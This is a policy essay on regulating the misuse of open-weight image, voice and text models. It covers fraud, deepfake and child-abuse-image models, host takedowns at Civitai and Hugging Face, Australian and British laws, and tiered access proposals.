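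Voice models are similar. A request for money in a cloned voice is ordinary speech, and it is harmful because the person whose voice was copied never agreed to it. People who are losing their voice need the same ability to copy a voice from a short recording. A company that runs a closed service can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud as proof of consent, but a user with the weights can skip that check.

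Developers and hosts can still do something about fraud. Casper and colleagues mention open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. A host could delete these without affecting the original model. They also describe ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. If police found a renamed model on a scammer's computer, these methods might identify the original. Tracing models wouldn't prevent fraud by itself, but it would help supply the missing evidence on how many scammers use open-weight models.

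### Civitai's ban and what followed

Thousands of people adapt models, but most of the results pass through a few hosts, so hosts can limit abuse even after a developer has lost control of a model. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained that the software site GitHub hosted several tools for making fake sexual images. One of them, DeepFaceLab, linked to a large website for such images. Distribution has since moved mainly to Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai reported that people used its site to train 446,000 LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model, in 2024.

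In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. It already prohibited sexual images of real people, but tens of thousands of models of real people had remained on the site. The news site 404 Media, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, called the ban a major blow to the trade in such images. Pressure from payment companies is effective because they can cut off a site's income without going to court. This should also worry people who make lawful adult material, because a payment company doesn't have to give them a hearing.

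Users responded to the ban by archiving more than 5,000 of the models and uploading them to Hugging Face. A few months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, about seven times the number uploaded. The comparison is rough, because the ban didn't depend on the tag and people keep other archives elsewhere. Still, beginners probably had fewer models to choose from after the ban and had to look harder for them.

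Hugging Face was slow to remove models made to generate sexual images of celebrities, including people who were minors in the source pictures. Its own policy forbade such models, yet some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests, and others were still available after the removals. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives American platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. This duty doesn't extend to the models that make such images, even though one model can produce any number of them.

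A similar deadline for models seems feasible. Hosts can also compare new uploads with the digital fingerprints of models removed by other hosts, which would catch exact copies like many of those from Civitai. A small change to the file would defeat the comparison, so staff would still have to check names, descriptions and sample pictures. That is a large job on a site like Hugging Face, which had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. But the host could start with image models named after real people.

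### Australia's rules for hosts

Australia has regulated model hosts directly since December 2024. A binding industry standard treats "model distribution platforms" as a separate kind of online service. These platforms must have terms against using their models to make child abuse material, and must enforce those terms. A company that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about misuse by Australians. People who upload models must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, the regulator can seek a penalty.

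A regulator in a fairly small market thus changed the terms of the best-known model host without restricting any developer. But Hugging Face's policy had already banned sexual images of minors, and the company failed to enforce it. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 suggestively named models in May 2026, but their search wasn't designed to measure the effect of the Australian rules. The time a host takes to remove a reported model would be a better measure, and regulators could require hosts to publish it.

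### Models made for child abuse imagery

Britain has gone beyond duties on hosts and outlawed some models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers fine-tuned models and LoRAs made for this purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

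According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. Making or possessing the images these models produce was already a crime in Britain, but the models themselves were legal, so police who found one on a laptop with no images could not charge the owner for having it.

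The factsheet adds that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A company that publishes a general image generator hasn't made it to produce child abuse images, even if it knows that some people will misuse it. The offence applies to the person who fine-tunes the generator for that purpose and to anyone who knowingly passes the result on. People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what a file was.

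An internet service also commits no offence by storing a user's model if it didn't know what the model was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly after finding out. This is fair to a host with hundreds of thousands of models, but it also gives the host a reason not to search its site, because a host that never searches will rarely know what it is storing. The British offence would therefore work better alongside a duty to search, which Kamachee and colleagues recommend for hosts generally.

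The offence was not in force in late August 2026, four months after the act became law. The act leaves the date to ministers. The parallel offence for tools that make intimate images of adults had taken effect in June, even though it carries a lower maximum sentence.

### Permission to test

Developers who test whether a model can make child abuse images risk breaking the law, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The Home Office minister David Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) that this leaves them unable to tell when their safeguards fail. The new act lets the government authorise particular people to run such tests without committing an offence. Ministers widened the plan during the bill's passage to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

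BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, who could examine a model before its release. The defence depends on regulations that ministers have to draft and Parliament has to approve, under the procedure in *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

This provision permits tests but doesn't require them, so a developer that would rather not know the result can publish its weights without testing. For open-weight models, an authorised tester would also need to fine-tune the model, or the test would miss the altered versions that offenders use. A government could require the test before publication without deciding in advance that any model must stay private.

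### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The British offence does not cover general-purpose models, but David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory has proposed withdrawing some of them because of diffuse harm. In December 2023 he reported that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images, contained links to more than 1,000 images that outside checks confirmed as child abuse material. He recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

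The recommendation was not binding. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024, when Runway, the company that had published it there, removed it. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so it is unclear whether the Stanford report influenced the decision. Other users soon uploaded copies to the site again.

By then the model had been public for nearly two years, and people had built tens of thousands of explicit versions on the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Removing the original did little about those versions. Removal could have made a difference if every large host had taken down both the original and the explicit versions at the same time, but that would also have disrupted the work of many people who used 1.5 for ordinary pictures. The episode is weak evidence about what a coordinated withdrawal could achieve,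 because nobody attempted one.

### Exceptions or a workable rule?

Someone who would restrict models only for catastrophic risk can accept the British offence without much difficulty. It treats a model made for child abuse imagery as a criminal's tool, and governments have long banned such tools regardless of how many deaths they cause. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, for example, it is already a crime to make or supply an article, including a computer program or data, knowing that it is designed for fraud. That would probably cover a text model that someone fine-tunes and sells to scammers.

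But anyone who accepts these laws can no longer claim that only a catastrophe justifies stopping the distribution of a model. They can still claim this about general models, which have many lawful users. A model's purpose is enough to justify restricting it if it was made for abuse, because there are few such models and lawful users lose almost nothing when they are removed.

The rule works when the purpose is visible, as when someone advertises a model with the name of an abuse victim. It is harder to apply to a LoRA that imitates an actress's face and contains nothing sexual. A user can combine the LoRA with an explicit image generator, but neither file proves that anyone intended this. Civitai avoided the problem by banning all models of real people. The ban also affected harmless parodies and portraits, but a host can reasonably decide that these aren't worth the risk.

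An Arkansas law of April 2025 applies to developers of general image generators. Kamachee and colleagues quote its central provision, under which the state's attorney general can sue a developer if someone used its technology to make a deepfake and the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Victims don't have to sue individually, which addresses one weakness of ordinary liability. The attorney general still has to show which generator made the image, and a court would have to decide what is reasonable for an open-weight model. A filter that users can delete in a minute probably shouldn't count. Filtering the training data and testing the model after hostile fine-tuning would be a much better defence.

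### Who should get which models?

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, proposes matching access to risk. Most models would stay fully open. If a powerful model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it, much as approved scientists can use the health records in UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running experiments without taking the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. In Transformer, the same writers suggest that access could also depend on an approved use.

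Limiting access to approved users works only if all of them keep the files secret. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Medical databases can leak too, but a leaked model is a tool that thousands of strangers can run.

The proposal mainly addresses weapons, cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure, so its conditions tighten as a model's general abilities grow. An image generator that fits on a laptop would probably remain fully open under it, as it would under Tse and colleagues' system of green, yellow and red zones. Tiers for diffuse harm would need different criteria. A developer might publish an image generator freely if it had filtered the training data and the model resisted fine-tuning reasonably well, but keep the weights of a generator that turns photographs into explicit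 video on its own servers. Researchers who build detection software could apply for the video generator's weights.

For text models and fraud, there is no obvious criterion for placing a model in a higher tier. Writing ability would be a poor one, because it is also the main reason people want the model.

### The cost to small developers and adults

Vetting researchers, running sandboxes and monitoring a staged release all take money and staff. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges these costs, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may especially burden small developers and academics. A university group that can afford to train a model may not be able to run it as a public service for six months before publishing it. Rules that make no allowance for this could leave open models to a few large companies, removing one of the main benefits of openness.

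The duties can vary with what a developer does. A company that trains a large video generator from scratch has already paid for a great deal of computing, so it can afford filtering and a test. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model to draw cartoons would only have to avoid designing their version for abuse. Hosts could provide a shared testing service for academics, though it would need funding.

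Adults who make lawful explicit material raise a different objection, that filtering against abuse also hinders them because both uses need nearly the same model abilities. Users abandoned the filtered second generation of Stable Diffusion partly for this reason, and a developer that filters voluntarily may lose its users to one that doesn't. A rule for all developers would prevent that, but it would also make the filters harder for lawful users to avoid.

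These users could fine-tune a filtered model to restore what the filter removed, and abusers could do the same. But a committed artist may spend an afternoon on this when a bored 15-year-old won't, and the artist can share the result if hosts allow it. Civitai still distributes explicit models while banning models of real people, which protects people from imitation and restricts lawful adult use much less than removing everything explicit would. That policy can't stop a person who trains a LoRA of a classmate at home and never uploads it. Only the original developer could have made this harder, by leaving explicit pictures out of the base model's training data.
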